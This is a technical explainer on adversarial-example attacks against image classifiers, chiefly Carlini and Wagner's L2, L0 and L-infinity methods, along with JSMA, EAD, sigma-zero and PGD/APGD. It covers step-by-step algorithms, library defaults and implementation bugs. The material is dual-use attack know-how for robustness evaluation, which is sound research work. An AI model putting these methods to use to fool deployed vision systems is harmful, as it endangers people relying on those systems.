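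The inputs are the image x, its true class y, the threshold κ, a starting value for c, a learning rate, the number of runs R and the number of steps per run N. The attack changes the pixels indirectly, by adjusting a list of unrestricted numbers w, one per pixel value, and computing the image from them with tanh, an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1.

1. Set the shortest distance so far to infinity, and set w₀ = arctanh(0.999999 · (2x − 1)), where arctanh is the inverse of tanh.
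2. Start a run: set w = w₀ and clear Adam's running averages.
3. Compute the altered image x′ = (tanh w + 1)/2.
4. Compute the logits Z(x′), the squared distance D = ‖x′ − x‖² and the margin loss L = max(Z_y(x′) − max over i≠y of Z_i(x′), −κ).
5. If a wrong class leads y by more than κ, count the run as a success. If D is also the shortest so far, save x′.
6. Take one Adam step on w to lower D + c·L.
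7. Go back to step 3 until the run has taken N steps.
8. Lower c after a success or raise it after a failure, by the binary search described earlier. Go back to step 2 until R runs are complete.
9. Round the saved image to 256 levels per pixel value, and repair it if rounding has restored the true class.
10. Return the saved image, or report a failure if there is none.

The reset in step 2 is easy to miss. *cw.py*, a PyTorch port of the script, omits it and creates w and the optimiser once, before the outer loop, so each run starts where the last one ended. A run whose c is too small can then count as a success only because it started from an adversarial image, and the search moves on to even smaller values of c.

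### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to respect the pixel limits.

The simplest way to keep pixels valid is to take a step and then clip every pixel to [0,1], which is called projected gradient descent. This can work poorly with an optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients, as Adam does. If Adam has been pushing a pixel down and clipping holds it at 0, the average still points down. When the gradient reverses, the pixel stays at 0 until the average reverses too.

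Another way is to let the pixels go out of range and clip them only inside the loss. The loss is then flat beyond the limits. Clipping turns a pixel at 1.2 into 1 before it reaches the classifier, so the loss has no slope to bring the pixel back, even if a darker pixel would help. In Carlini and Wagner's printed formula, the size term still uses the unclipped value and would pull the pixel back. The pixel gets stuck permanently only if the code clips it in both terms.

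The tanh substitution makes clipping unnecessary, because (tanh w + 1)/2 lies between 0 and 1 for every w. The table gives the mean L2 distances for all three methods with the clipped logit gap in the targeted MNIST experiment described earlier. All of these attacks succeeded.

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
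| Clip inside the loss | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| tanh substitution | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the loss gave distances 12 to 24 per cent larger than tanh. Clipping after each step came within about 2 per cent of tanh and was slightly better on the harder targets. On this evidence, it works as well as tanh in practice, despite the concern about Adam's memory. The choice of method mattered more for weak losses. For random targets, with the gap between probabilities as the loss, the attack succeeded 44 per cent of the time with tanh, at a mean distance of 3.22, and 74 per cent of the time with clipping after each step, at a mean distance of 15.06.

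### Black and white pixels

The tanh substitution has a cost at the ends of the range. When w changes a little, the pixel changes by

2x′(1 − x′)

times as much. This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01, and zero for one that is exactly black or white. It multiplies the gradients of the loss and the size term equally, so it doesn't alter the balance between them at any pixel. It does alter how quickly each pixel gets there.

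Pixels at exactly 0 or 1 cause a further problem. Arctanh is infinite there, and an infinite w has a zero gradient, so the pixel can never move. The usual remedy is the factor 0.999999 in step 1, which pulls every pixel very slightly towards grey before the conversion. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, *cw.py* and *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner* (Villalba, 2020) use this factor, while Carlini's script uses 0.9999995. The adversarial-attacks-pytorch library has no such factor, so it freezes every pure black or white pixel, including most of the background in MNIST images.

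Even with the factor, these pixels change slowly at first. A white pixel begins at w = 7.25, where its gradient is 500,000 times smaller than a mid-grey pixel's. Adam largely makes up for this, because it moves w by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. But w still has to move so far that, at a learning rate of 0.01, a white pixel needs hundreds of steps to darken by 0.01, while a mid-grey pixel needs two. After 50 steps in a constant direction, the grey pixel could have changed by 0.23 and the white one by about a millionth. A short attack on images with black backgrounds therefore mostly changes their grey pixels, unless its learning rate is much higher.

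Users also have to match the pixel range to the code. Carlini's script expects pixels from −0.5 to 0.5. If an image is in [0,1], the script takes the arctanh of a number above 1 for every pixel brighter than mid-grey, which is undefined. The default range in *cw.py* is −1 to 1, on the grounds that PyTorch users normalise their images first. That range is right only if the normalisation subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5. It also doubles every L2 distance compared with the −0.5 to 0.5 range. Because the attack squares the distance, an image then needs a c four times as large.

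### Adam, step counts and early stopping

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam found them much faster. In 92 per cent of cases, Adam came within 5 per cent of the optimum in 1,000 steps, though they ran 10,000 for completeness.

The script has an option to stop a run early. After each tenth of the run, it checks whether the objective has fallen by at least 0.01 per cent since the last check, and ends the run if it hasn't. When Rony and colleagues allowed nine runs of 10,000 steps with early stopping, the attack used an average of 54,007 of the possible 90,000 gradient computations on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet.

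However, the check sums the objectives over a whole batch of images. If most of the batch has stalled, the run can end while one image is still improving, so an image's result may depend on the others in its batch. The check in adversarial-attacks-pytorch is more lenient because it ends the attack only if the total has risen since the last check. But with the default of 50 steps, the checks are only five steps apart, so a brief rise can end the attack. According to Foolbox's documentation, its early-stopping option ends the inner search once it finds an adversarial example. An attack that really did this would never shrink the first adversarial perturbation it found, so it's safest to turn the option off when the distances matter.

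### Saving the best image

With κ = 0, the attack keeps crossing the boundary instead of settling on it.

In the example classifier, the attack runs plain gradient descent on the pixels with c = 0.10 and a step size of 0.1. The perturbation first crosses B's boundary on the eighth step, at a length of 0.208. The size term then pulls it back to 0.166, and it soon cycles through lengths of 0.165, 0.182, 0.196 and 0.207. Only 0.207 fools the classifier, so once the cycle begins, an attack that returned its last iterate would fail at three of every four stopping points. It could also fail because the outer loop's last run may have used a c that was too small.

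Saving the smallest successful perturbation from any step of any run solves both problems. The learning rate then determines how close that perturbation is to the boundary. With a step size of 0.01, the example attack overshoots to at most 0.201. In *nn robust attacks* (2016), the introduction to his code, Carlini writes that changing each setting in one direction makes the attack stronger and changing it in the other makes it faster. For the learning rate, this holds only with enough steps, because a short run with a small learning rate may not reach the boundary.

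### Random starts

Gradient descent can end in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner recommend running it from several starting points, drawn uniformly from a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

In the example, the attack from the original image reaches class B at a distance of 0.2 and misses class C, which is closer, at 0.12. A random start within 0.2 of the image has a 42 per cent chance of landing where C is the highest-scoring wrong class, and with c = 0.10, descent from there leads to C. With five such starts, at least one would reach C 93 per cent of the time.

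Random starts probably help less on real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random perturbation of length 0.2 changes each by only about 0.004, in a direction that has little effect on the logits. Carlini's script has no random starts. *cw.py* can add random noise to w with a standard deviation of 0.001, but this moves a mid-grey pixel by only about 0.0005 and a white one by almost nothing. Neither script implements the random starts described in the paper, so anyone who wants them has to write the code.

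### Rounding to 256 levels

An image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attack searches over continuous values from 0 to 1, then multiplies the result by 255 and rounds it. If the original pixel value was a whole number on the 0-to-255 scale, rounding removes any change smaller than half a step, which is about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Whether this matters depends on how thinly the attack spreads the perturbation. The table shows how much each value would change if the perturbation were spread evenly, based on Carlini and Wagner's mean L2 distances for the easiest target.

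| Dataset | Values per image | Mean L2 distance | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.36 | 12 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17 | 0.8 levels |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 0.32 | 0.16 levels |

On ImageNet, rounding would completely erase a perturbation spread evenly across the pixels. Real perturbations are uneven, so their larger changes survive, but rounding can easily return an image that barely crossed the decision boundary to its original class.

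When rounding undoes the attack, Carlini and Wagner use a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time until the image is adversarial again. Suppose pixels in the example could take only multiples of 0.1. The smallest perturbation lowers pixel 4 from 0.5 to just under 0.38, which rounds to 0.4, where A still leads C by 0.2. The search tries moving each pixel by one level and keeps the change that lowers the score gap most. Lowering pixel 4 to 0.3 puts C ahead by 0.8, so the attack succeeds again, but the L2 size has grown from 0.12 to 0.2. For a large image, the search can use the gradient to rank the pixels instead of trying them all. Carlini and Wagner report that the search never failed, and their success rates count only rounded images.

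They also wrote that rounding would "slightly degrade" an adversarial example. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. They compared the success rates of 20 public attack tools before and after conversion to whole numbers, and the rate fell for 14 of them. The gap exceeded 50 per cent for eight tools and 70 per cent for six, and in the worst cases success fell from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. For ten of the 14, changing the settings could not reduce the problem.

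The two findings can be reconciled. Bu and colleagues trace the remark to experiments on MNIST, where a typical change spans many pixel levels, so rounding hardly matters. Carlini and Wagner warn that rounding can't be ignored when perturbations are as small as theirs, and they repair the damage it does, but many public tools don't.

The DDN attack by Rony and colleagues rounds the image at every iteration, so it needs no separate repair and counts only valid images as successes. Rounding matters most when the attacker has to deliver an image file. In a test of the network itself, which accepts any number between 0 and 1, the unrounded distance is also meaningful, provided the tester states which distance is reported.

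### Default settings in public libraries

The attack's defaults vary widely between libraries. The table includes ARES, a robustness library, and MindArmour, whose settings appear in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*. All seven implementations use κ = 0.

| Implementation | Runs over c | Steps per run | Starting c | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
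| Carlini's script | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| *cw.py* | 5 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| MindArmour | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| adversarial-attacks-pytorch | 1 (fixed c) | 50 | 1 | 0.01 |

The defaults of the last two libraries are too small to be reliable. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs ten steps, a hundredth of what Adam usually needed in Carlini and Wagner's tests. It replaces Adam with a line search, which tries several step lengths along each direction, but that is unlikely to make up the difference. adversarial-attacks-pytorch never searches for c, so an image that needs a c above 1 counts as a failed attack. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, mention a fixed c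 as a way to speed up the attack, which is reasonable for a quick look but not for measuring distances.

ARES takes few but large steps, so it can cover the distance but may stop some way past the boundary. *cw.py* takes enough steps but may not reach a large enough c. It starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by ten after each failure, so its fifth and last run uses c = 10. Rony and colleagues found MNIST images whose best c was 32 on the [0,1] scale.

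A high success rate doesn't show the settings were adequate. Rony and colleagues ran the non-targeted attack on ImageNet with three budgets, and it succeeded on every image with all three.

| Budget | Mean L2, MNIST | Mean L2, CIFAR-10 | Mean L2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 runs of 25 steps | 1.74 | 0.19 | 1.58 |
| 1 run of 100 steps | 1.59 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 9 runs of 10,000 steps | 1.40 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

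On ImageNet, the smallest budget made the network look more than three times as robust as the largest. This probably understates the risk of small defaults, because Rony and colleagues tuned the learning rate and c for the two short attacks on each dataset. Carlini's settings are a sensible starting point, and cutting the steps to 1,000 per run is usually safe. Papernot and colleagues ask anyone who publishes results to report the library version and every setting, since a weak implementation can make a model look robust.

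### The original results

Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, which was then the strongest non-targeted L2 attack. On ImageNet, both attacks succeeded on every image, with a mean distance of 0.32 for theirs and 0.91 for DeepFool. The 0.32 probably comes from their best case, the easiest of 100 sampled target classes, rather than from a single non-targeted run, although its column is headed "untargeted". The distance was 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the hardest sampled target.

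Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018 with a single non-targeted attack per image. In the table, C&W stands for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The distances are means over successful attacks, and success rates below 100 per cent are in brackets.

| Dataset | C&W, 2017 | DeepFool, 2017 | C&W, 2018 | DeepFool, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.40 | 1.97 (75.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.18 (99.7%) |
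| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.38 (98.5%) |

In Rony and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, DeepFool's distance was lower than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, reversing the original result. Its median was also lower (0.27 against 0.40) with failures counted as very large distances, so its few failures don't explain the reversal. Much of Carlini and Wagner's original lead on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may have come from a weak implementation of DeepFool. They had written their own version, while Rony and colleagues used Foolbox's, and DeepFool's distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.85 to 0.18 even though both teams used the same network architecture.

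## Running the L0 and L-infinity attacks

The L2 attack works partly because the squared L2 norm has a useful gradient at every altered pixel. The L0 and L-infinity norms don't, and plain gradient descent on the penalised objective fails with both, for different reasons.

L0 counts altered pixels, so it changes only in jumps. In the example classifier, the L2 attack lowers the four pixels by 0.16, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. Shrinking pixel 4's change from 0.04 to 0.01 leaves the count at 4. The count drops to 3 only when that change reaches exactly zero. Until then, the slope of the count is zero, so gradient descent can't be used to choose which pixel to restore.

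The L-infinity norm has a gradient, but only at the pixel value that has changed most. Carlini and Wagner tried gradient descent on this norm directly and got very poor results. Suppose one value has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The norm penalises only the first, so the next step shrinks that change while the loss term pushes the second past it. The following step does the reverse, and the attack can go back and forth indefinitely. Large images make this worse. If 100 values have changed too much, the norm reduces only one of those changes per step, while the loss term can increase the other 99.

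The original remedy for each norm is to solve a series of smoother problems.

### L0: removing pixels one at a time

The L0 attack begins by letting every pixel change and then takes pixels away.

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the allowed pixels.
2. If it fails, stop and return the previous round's result.
3. Multiply each allowed pixel's change by the slope of the score gap at that pixel. The product measures how much the pixel contributes to closing the gap.
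4. Fix the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value, and go back to step 1.

In the example, all the changes are decreases and the contributions in each round add up to 1.0, the initial gap.

| Round | Allowed pixels | Changes | Contributions | Pixel removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.167, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 2 |
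| 3 | 1, 3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | none | attack fails | | |

The attack returns the round 4 result, which lowers pixel 1 by 0.25. The L2 size has grown from 0.2 to 0.25, while the number of altered pixels has fallen from four to one. Pixels 2 and 3 tie in round 2, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as minimal but possibly not the minimum. No pixel can be removed from the set, but a different, smaller set may exist. Suppose pixel 1 could fall by only 0.2. Rounds 1 to 3 would go as before, but pixel 1 alone could then close only 0.8 of the gap, so the attack would return pixels 1 and 3. Yet lowering pixel 4 alone by 0.12 would bring class C level with A. The attack misses this option because it removes pixel 4 in the first round, since that pixel contributes little to reaching class B, and never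 restores a removed pixel.

Even "minimal" slightly overstates the result, because each round tries only one removal. In the same variant, lowering pixel 3 to black would close the gap, at least to a tie, without changing pixel 1. The attack never tests this because pixel 3 contributes less than pixel 1 when both can change.

The inner L2 attack can be cruder than the one in the previous section because it is used mainly to rank pixels. It starts with a very small c, such as 0.0001, and doubles it until the attack succeeds, with no binary search afterwards. Each round also starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one. With these shortcuts, the L0 attack is about as fast as a single L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much slower on ImageNet.

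Carlini's script saves more time by stopping each L2 run at its first success and removing several pixels per round. It removes at most 0.3 times the square root of the number of altered pixels, rounded up, which is nine pixels when all 784 in an MNIST image have changed and three when 100 have. It also ends the round as soon as it removes a pixel whose contribution exceeds 0.01.

### The selection rule in print and in code

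The paper's formula for choosing which pixel to remove has a sign problem. It picks the pixel i with the smallest g_i · δ_i, where g is the gradient of the loss. A useful change lowers the loss, so its product is negative, and the formula as written removes the most useful pixel first. In the example, the four products are −0.64, −0.16, −0.16 and −0.04, so the formula removes pixel 1, which helps the most.

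Carlini's script instead multiplies the absolute change by the absolute gradient and removes the pixels with the smallest products, which is clearly what the paper intends. For colour images, however, the script sums the changes in a pixel's three channels before taking the absolute value. A pixel whose red value rises by 0.1 and whose green value falls by 0.1 therefore has a product of zero and is among the first removed.

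The script also uses the gradient of the whole objective, whereas the paper uses the gradient of the loss alone. At an image that has passed the success check, the margin loss is almost always flat, so only the size term contributes a gradient, which is proportional to the pixel's change. The script therefore ranks pixels roughly by their squared change. Because it takes the gradient with respect to the tanh variable w, a pixel that has reached black or white gets a very low score even if it has changed a lot.

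In the example the order stays the same, because the L2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its slope. On a real network the order can differ, and Carlini and Wagner report that ranking pixels by their change alone gives L0 distances 1.5 times as large. A new implementation should compute the gradient of the unclipped gap separately and rank the pixels with it.

### JSMA: adding pixels

JSMA, the L0 attack that Carlini and Wagner set out to beat, works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding them until the label changes. *The Limitations of Deep Learning* (2015), which introduced JSMA, reports a 97 per cent success rate for targeted attacks that changed 4.02 per cent of the input values on average.

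The original attack needs a target class. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) gives a non-targeted version that lowers the true class's output instead of raising a target's. Each step of the variant that darkens pixels goes as follows.

1. For every pair of pixels, add up the slopes of the true class's output. Call the sum α.
2. Add up the slopes of all the other classes' outputs for the same pair. Call this sum β.
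3. Among pairs with α above zero and β below zero, choose the one with the largest −αβ.
4. Set both pixels to black, and stop if the label has changed.

JSMA searches over pairs of pixels because a single pixel seldom meets both conditions. The outputs can be probabilities or logits, and the example shows how much this choice matters.

With probabilities, β always equals −α, because probabilities add up to 1. The slopes of A's probability are 0.53, 0.26, 0.26 and 1.21, so the attack picks pixels 1 and 4 and sets both to black. The classifier then outputs C. The attack moved both pixels by 0.5, although lowering one of them by a little over 0.12 would have been enough.

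With logits, the attack can't start because no pair meets the condition on β. The summed logits of B and C have slopes 4, 2, 2 and 9, so darkening any pixel lowers that sum as well as A's logit. Brightening pixels doesn't help either, because it raises A's logit.

Checking every pair also takes a lot of computation. An ImageNet image in Carlini and Wagner's tests has 268,203 values, so each step takes about 2^36 operations. They therefore recorded JSMA as always failing on ImageNet. They say that its success rate drops sharply without the search over pairs.

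Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack succeeded on every ImageNet image. It changed a mean of 48 pixels, about 0.05 per cent of the image, in the column headed "untargeted". As with the L2 figures, this is probably for the easiest of 100 sampled targets. The mean was 410 pixels for a random target and 5,200 for the hardest. On the smaller datasets, with the easiest target, the attack changed 8.5 pixels on MNIST and 5.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 17 and 20 for the better version of JSMA. It was two to ten times slower than JSMA.

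A stronger attack also changed what researchers could conclude about the classifier. Carlini and Wagner used their attacks to turn an all-black MNIST image into one the network classified as a chosen digit, and none of the digits were recognisable. JSMA's designers had run the same experiment with their weaker attack and could clearly recognise the digits 0, 2, 3 and 5, which might have suggested that the network required something like a real digit.

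Wiyatno and Xu found that the non-targeted version usually needs one or two more steps than a targeted attack on the easiest class. Their "maximal" version, which considers every class and both directions at each step, changed an average of 14.9 pixels on MNIST. When they changed pixel values in steps of 0.1 and capped each pixel's total change at 0.5, the average rose to 31.5 pixels but the L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

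Wiyatno and Xu's tests also contradict Carlini and Wagner's finding, described earlier, that JSMA fails on defensively distilled networks even when it uses logits. On networks distilled at temperature 100, the logit versions succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time on all three datasets, while the probability versions succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. Wiyatno and Xu put no limit on the number of altered pixels, which may explain the disagreement.

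JSMA's remaining advantage is speed. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, weight JSMA's scores by the output probabilities and the input values. The probability weighting makes classes with negligible probability count less than the most likely alternative class. Their versions ran more than 50 times faster than Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on CIFAR-10, with competitive results in some cases.

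### EAD: using L1 to get sparse changes

Another way to alter few pixels is to penalise the L1 norm, which favours sparse changes and has a slope wherever a pixel has changed. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add it to Carlini and Wagner's L2 objective:

minimise c · (margin loss) + β‖δ‖_1 + ‖δ‖_2².

The combination of L1 and squared L2 is called an elastic-net penalty. With β = 0, the attack reduces to the L2 attack. In the example, if c is large enough for the attack to reach B, increasing β gradually concentrates the change on pixel 1.

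| β | Decreases in pixels 1 to 4 | L1 size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.20, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ordinary descent does not easily produce the exact zeros in this table. The slope of the L1 norm has the same size however small the change is, and it flips sign at zero, so a descent step tends to jump over zero instead of landing on it. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on only the other two terms, applies the same L1 shrinkage step as PDPGD with β as the amount of shrinkage, and then clips the pixels to [0,1].

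The standard method shrinks by β times the step size, but the published formula shrinks by β, so its effective L1 weight in the objective is β divided by the step size. With EAD's usual settings, β = 0.001 and a first step size of 0.01, the effective weight starts at 0.1 and grows as the steps get smaller.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the shrinkage step was necessary by minimising the same objective with Adam and the tanh substitution. On MNIST, with random targets, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the mean L1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27, compared with a drop from 22.63 to 13.56 with EAD.

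For the main comparison, they used β = 0.001 and kept the successful image with the smallest L1 distance. The attacks again targeted random classes, and all succeeded.

| Dataset | L2 attack: L1, L2, L-infinity | EAD: L1, L2, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22.46, 1.97, 0.51 | 14.11, 2.21, 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.62, 0.39, 0.04 | 6.07, 0.61, 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 232.2, 0.71, 0.03 | 40.9, 1.60, 0.29 |

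On ImageNet, EAD cut the L1 distance by more than 80 per cent, but it more than doubled the L2 distance and made the largest change about ten times as large.

EAD's examples also transferred better than the L2 attack's. With κ = 50, almost 99 per cent of the examples EAD made on an ordinary MNIST network also fooled a distilled one, while the L2 attack peaked at about 88 per cent with κ = 40. Carlini and Wagner had reported 100 per cent for the L2 attack at that setting, so part of EAD's lead may come from differences between the two experiments.

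A small L1 distance doesn't guarantee that few pixels were altered, because many tiny changes can add up to a small total. In later tests on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 attacks, EAD altered a median of 800 of the 3,072 values, while a dedicated L0 attack needed only 32.

### σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for L0

That dedicated attack is σ-zero. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the pixel count with a smooth approximation:

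sum over i of δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

Each term is zero for an unaltered value and approaches 1 as the change grows. For decreases of 0.16, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04, the terms are 0.96, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.62. They add up to 3.3, while the true count of changed values is 4. The slope at pixel 4's change of 0.04 is about 26 times as steep as at pixel 1's change of 0.16, so descent shrinks the small change and has little effect on the large one. With the squared L2 norm, the slope is steepest for the largest change, so descent reduces that change most.

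The attack minimises this sum divided by d, the number of input values, plus the margin loss with κ = 0. It also adds 1 to the loss while the classifier is right, but this constant doesn't affect the gradient. The trade-off weight c is fixed at d, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10, because multiplying the objective by d gives the approximate pixel count plus d times the margin loss. Cinà and colleagues describe the objective as needing no trade-off weight. In principle, a network with extremely small logits could still make the margin loss too small relative to the pixel count.

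The approximation alone leaves many tiny changes because its slope approaches zero as a change shrinks to zero. The attack therefore sets every change below a cut-off to zero and adjusts the cut-off as it runs. Each iteration has five steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Take a step of size η in the downhill direction, and clip the pixels to [0,1]. The step size starts at 1.
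3. Set every change smaller than the cut-off to zero. The cut-off starts at 0.3.
4. Reduce η along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first.
5. Raise the cut-off by 0.01η if the image fools the classifier, and lower it by the same amount if it doesn't.

In the example, the scaled gradient at the start is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25). The first gradient step turns pixels 1 to 3 black and lowers pixel 4 by 0.25. Step 3 restores pixel 4 because its change is below the cut-off, and the classifier already outputs B with three pixels altered. Early steps are large and overshoot, but the search becomes finer as η shrinks. The attack keeps the successful result with the fewest altered values.

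When Cinà and colleagues removed the cut-off in a separate test, the attack changed every input value slightly. The smooth approximation indicates which changes to shrink, but the cut-off produces the zeros.

They compared σ-zero with other attacks, running 1,000 iterations with the same settings for every model. The table gives the median number of altered values for two CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet models. Each colour channel is counted separately, so these numbers aren't comparable with Carlini and Wagner's 48 pixels. BB, the Brendel and Bethge attack, starts from an image that already fools the classifier and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

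| Model | EAD | FMN | BB | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra data | 90 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 | 800 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 460 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity | 572 | 58 | 31 | 23 |

BB comes close to σ-zero but is far slower on large images. On the undefended ImageNet model, BB took 232 seconds per image and σ-zero took 1.2 seconds. FMN was slightly faster than σ-zero but altered about twice as many values.

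σ-zero also did well against attacks that fix the number of altered values in advance. It had the highest success rate in all but one of the comparisons, according to Cinà and colleagues. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model on which a version of Sparse-PGD, a gradient attack with a fixed limit on altered values, succeeded 84.6 per cent of the time with 50 values, against 82.7 per cent for σ-zero. For a new L0 evaluation, σ-zero is a better first choice than the original attack, provided the threat model counts channels. An evaluation that counts whole pixels needs a version that groups the three channels.

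### L-infinity: lowering a ceiling

For L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on whatever exceeds a ceiling τ:

minimise c · (margin loss) + sum over i of max( |δ_i| − τ, 0 ).

The penalty applies to every change above τ at once, so two large changes can no longer alternate as the largest. τ starts at 1, the largest possible change to a pixel. If a run succeeds with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the last result. Otherwise it stops.

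In the example, the last success is at τ = 0.9^20, or 0.122. The next ceiling is 0.109, below the true minimum of 0.111, so no successful perturbation can stay under it. The result is 9 per cent too large. With a factor of 0.9, the error can reach 11 per cent even when every run works perfectly. A factor closer to 1 would reduce the error but require more runs.

The L-infinity attack also has to choose c. Above the ceiling, the penalty pulls each value back with a slope of 1, while the loss pushes pixel 1 with a slope of 4c. If c is above 0.25, the loss is stronger and pixel 1 goes above the ceiling. A smaller c works because the penalty doesn't oppose the loss below the ceiling, but it takes more steps. The search therefore starts with a very small c and doubles it after each failure, as in the L0 attack.

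The formula printed in the paper has δ_i where it should have |δ_i|, which matters whenever an attack darkens pixels. All the changes in the example are negative, so the printed penalty would be zero for every τ, and plain gradient descent would leave the largest change at 0.16. The printed stopping test also omits the absolute value. A negative change is always below τ, so the attack would keep lowering τ and never stop.

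Two public implementations include the absolute value: *attack_cw.py*, which adapts Carlini's code, and Villalba's (2020) *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*. Both also lower the ceiling faster. If the largest change in a successful run is below τ, they reset τ to that change before multiplying it by 0.9. In the example, with plain gradient descent, the first run ends with a largest change of 0.16, so the next ceilings are 0.144, 0.130 and 0.117. The attack reaches 0.117 after four successful runs, whereas the original schedule takes 21 runs to reach 0.122. Both stop when τ falls to 1/256, about one pixel level.

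However, neither implementation checks that the changes are below τ before counting a run as a success. This does little harm in *attack_cw.py*, because Foolbox, the library it uses, keeps the smallest adversarial perturbation found at any step. Villalba's version ends a run as soon as the image fools the classifier, unless the user turns early stopping off. Since each run starts from the previous adversarial image, a run can end at the first step without shrinking any of the changes.

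The same version averages the penalty over all the input values, while the paper sums it. For a CIFAR-10 image, averaging makes the penalty 3,072 times weaker relative to the loss. The version's starting c of 0.001 therefore acts like a c of about 3 in the paper's formula, so the search may begin with a c already too large for the penalty to hold pixels at the ceiling.

The original results for L-infinity were less impressive than those for L0. On ImageNet, the L-infinity attack, the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version all had a mean distance of 0.004 in the "untargeted" column and succeeded on every image. A distance of 0.004 is one level out of 256, the smallest change an image file can store, so the comparison left almost no room for one attack to beat another.

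On MNIST, with the easiest target, Carlini and Wagner's attack had a mean distance of 0.13, against 0.14 for the iterative method. On CIFAR-10 the iterative method was better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner say their attacks found closer examples for every norm and dataset. Their attack did better with difficult targets. For a random ImageNet class, its mean distance was 0.006, against 0.01 for the iterative method, while the one-step method succeeded only 2 per cent of the time.

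### Projected gradient descent on the gap

The iterative method's good results suggest a simpler approach for L-infinity, which is to fix the budget ε and take the size out of the objective. Projected gradient descent then only has to lower the score gap:

next image = P( current image − η · sign(gradient of the gap) ).

The projection P clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε, then clips the pixel itself to [0,1]. Taking the gradient's sign moves every pixel by the same amount η, which suits a norm that measures only the largest change. Other norms need a different step and projection. Under L2, the attack steps along the gradient and shortens the perturbation if it is longer than ε. Under L0, it can keep the k largest changes and undo the rest.

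This attack has no c to choose and doesn't need the floor at −κ, because the budget already limits the perturbation. With ε = 0.12 and η = 0.03, the example attack lowers all four pixels by 0.03 per step. The gap falls from 1.0 to 0.73, 0.46, 0.19 and then −0.08, so the classifier is wrong after four steps.

The step size η still matters. The attack keeps jumping across the best region if η is too large, and may run out of iterations if η is too small. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations for most fixed step sizes, so running many iterations isn't evidence of a strong attack.

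### APGD's step-size rule

Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD or APGD, chooses the step size from its own progress. The user sets only the number of iterations. With the score gap as the loss, it works like this:

- The step size starts at 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.
- Each update combines 75 per cent of the new projected step with 25 per cent of the previous move, then projects the result again.
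- At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint lowered the gap.
- It also halves the step size if the smallest gap found so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change there.
- After halving, it restarts from the image with the smallest gap so far.

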